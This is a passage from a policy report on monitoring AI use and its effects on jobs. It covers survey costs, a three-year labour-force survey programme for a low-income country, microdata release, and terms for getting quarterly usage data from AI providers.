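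Its agreements with companies are similarly loose. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) includes a joint statement in which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agree to share "insights" about AI use in the UK and to join a working group. The statement does not specify datasets, breakdowns or a publication schedule. More than 20 large employers, including BT, Accenture and EDF, have separately signed up to the UK government's *AI Adoption Insights agreement* (2026). It commits them to sharing aggregated data on how they use AI at work, but lists only what the data "may include".

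Employers that volunteer data are probably more enthusiastic about AI than others, so their data can't show how common AI is in British firms. The data could still show how a bank reorganised its clerical work after buying an AI tool, which a household survey can't. The institute also inherits a data partnership with LinkedIn, where office workers are much easier to find than cleaners or builders. The institute intends to publish "selected analysis", which would let a government hold back awkward findings. Publishing the dashboards on fixed dates, as statistical offices do with unemployment figures, would reduce that risk.

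The table compares the institute with other sources of monitoring and standards.

| | What it offers | Main limit for a low-income country |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Economics Institute | A model for combining official and company data | Covers the UK and draws on other advanced economies |
| EU | Comparable surveys of people and firms; a proposal for dedicated monitoring of jobs | Depends on large, regular surveys in every member state |
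| US federal agencies | A business survey every two weeks; exposure categories based partly on Claude and Copilot use | The business survey excludes firms without employees; the categories describe American jobs |
| ITU | Expert work on survey questions about AI use | AI was not yet among its core household indicators in 2025 |
| ILO | Standard definitions of employment and occupations; an exposure index | Its standards cover work, not AI use |

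The American exposure categories show that an official agency can already use published company data. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics combined that data with other sources, and a poor country relying on Claude data alone would be describing a very small group of people.

The EU is at an earlier stage than the UK in building a dedicated body. The June 2026 workshop in Brussels was meant to inform a proposal for one. Eurostat already surveys people in every member state using the same AI questions, which gives the EU a strong starting point.

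For everyone else, the ITU's work comes closest to a common standard. If the ITU added one AI question to its core indicators, countries that use those indicators as a template would have a reason to ask it in the same way. The UN Statistical Commission, in which national statistical offices agree on global standards, could go further and define an "active AI user" for both surveys and company data. A workable definition would be a person who used a generative AI tool at least once in the past three months, because this matches the European and Brazilian surveys. Companies would still have to estimate how many accounts belong to the same person.

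### What a national survey costs

Survey costs vary widely, but the Demographic and Health Surveys give a rough guide. After the American cuts, the Gates Foundation and Bloomberg Philanthropies made grants totaling $43 million. That averages $2.9 million for each of the 15 surveys under way in May 2026, or $2.0 million if the six recently released datasets are also counted. If a survey visits 10,000 to 15,000 homes, the cost is about $140 to $290 per home.

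The true cost per survey may be lower than this range, because the grants also have to pay for later surveys, or higher, because governments and other donors often contribute as well. The cancelled American contract works out at nearly $10 million for each survey the cancellation stopped, though it would have paid for several more years of work. Health surveys tend to need longer interviews than labour force surveys, so a labour force survey is more likely to fall near the bottom of the range.

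The example survey includes interviews with 20,000 adults. At three adults per home, this requires visiting about 6,700 homes and costs roughly $0.9 million to $1.9 million per round.

### A three-year programme for the example country

Suppose the example country already runs a labour force survey every year and starts the programme in 2027. It would add AI questions to all three rounds and double the number of interviews in the capital region in the first and last rounds.

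| Step | When | Extra cost over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Add four questions on AI use and phone ownership | 2027, 2028, 2029 | $0.2–0.4 million |
| Interview 6,000 more adults in the capital | 2027 and 2029 | $0.6–1.2 million |
| Release anonymised individual records | Within a year of each round | Mostly staff time |
| Agree on data with AI providers | Signed in 2027, then updated quarterly | Mostly staff time |

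The programme would cost about $0.8 million to $1.6 million in addition to the cost of the existing survey. A country without an annual survey would need another $2.8 million to $5.8 million to run the three survey rounds.

The questions are cheap to add because the interviewers are already in the home. If they take two minutes per adult, a round of 20,000 adults needs about 670 more hours of interviewing. At six hours a day, that is 111 days' work, or just over five months for one interviewer. At the pace of Rwanda's labour force survey, the whole round would take about 97 interviewer-months, so the questions would add roughly 5% to the fieldwork. Travel and training would cost the same, so the total cost would probably rise by a smaller percentage.

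Leaving out the extra interviews in 2028 saves money without weakening the estimate of the trend. The slope of a straight line fitted to three equally spaced and equally precise figures is the last figure minus the first, divided by two, so the middle figure doesn't affect it. The 2028 round is still worth running at its normal size because it can show whether a change was sudden.

With a sample of 2,400 young women in the capital in both 2027 and 2029, the survey could reliably detect a change of about 4 percentage points in AI use if 20% of them used AI at the start. This should be precise enough, since use among Latvian internet users rose by 23 points in a single year. If 5% of the young women held clerical jobs at the start, the smallest detectable change in that share would be 2.2 points, so the survey could miss the loss of a third of those jobs. If the office could fund more interviews,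 it should use them to enlarge the sample of young women in the capital.

A programme that starts in 2027 also can't collect data for earlier years. Before fieldwork begins, the office should find the individual records from its 2022 survey, if there was one, and use the interviewers' written descriptions to give each job a detailed occupation code. A small team could do this in a few months. The recoded records would extend the employment series back to before ChatGPT's release, although the series on AI use would still begin in 2027.

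### Releasing the records every year

If the office releases the individual records, or microdata, every year, outside researchers can test claims it didn't anticipate and apply new exposure scores to old interviews. The files should include the survey weights, the exact question wording and a code showing which respondents come from the same neighbourhood, without naming it. Researchers need that code to calculate margins of error.

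Removing names doesn't make the records anonymous. A district may have only one female notary aged 27, and anyone who knows her could look up her income. The office can publish a file with age bands, broad occupations and large regions, and keep the detailed version for approved researchers in a secure room or on a monitored server. Researchers would need the detailed version for the example claim.

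### Negotiating with the providers

The New Delhi pledge gives the country something to cite when it approaches companies. It should ask each large signatory for a short quarterly table, with these terms in writing:

1. Active users and messages each month, by region and broad type of task, going back to November 2022 where the company still has the data.
2. Separate rows for consumer and business accounts, so that a move from one to the other doesn't look like a fall in use.
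3. The definition of an active user, the smallest count the company will publish and the amount of noise it adds.
4. Three months' notice of any change in method, with at least one quarter calculated both ways.
5. A yearly check of the calculations by an auditor whom both sides accept.

Britain's agreement with employers is a useful template for length and tone, but "may include" should become "will include".

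A small country has little bargaining power on its own. The eight countries in Microsoft's East Africa group could negotiate together for separate national figures in one standard format, which would also spare the companies eight sets of talks. If a company refuses to provide regional figures on privacy grounds, yearly national totals would still be worth accepting, since they need much less added noise than monthly figures for small areas.

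The survey has to continue even if those talks fail or a donor withdraws, as donors did from many statistical offices in 2025. The AI questions should therefore be part of the core questionnaire, and the country should pay for them from the same budget as the questions on jobs and hours. Donors can fund the extra interviews in the capital. If that money runs out, estimates for the capital would be less precise, but the office would still have a national series with the same questions every year.
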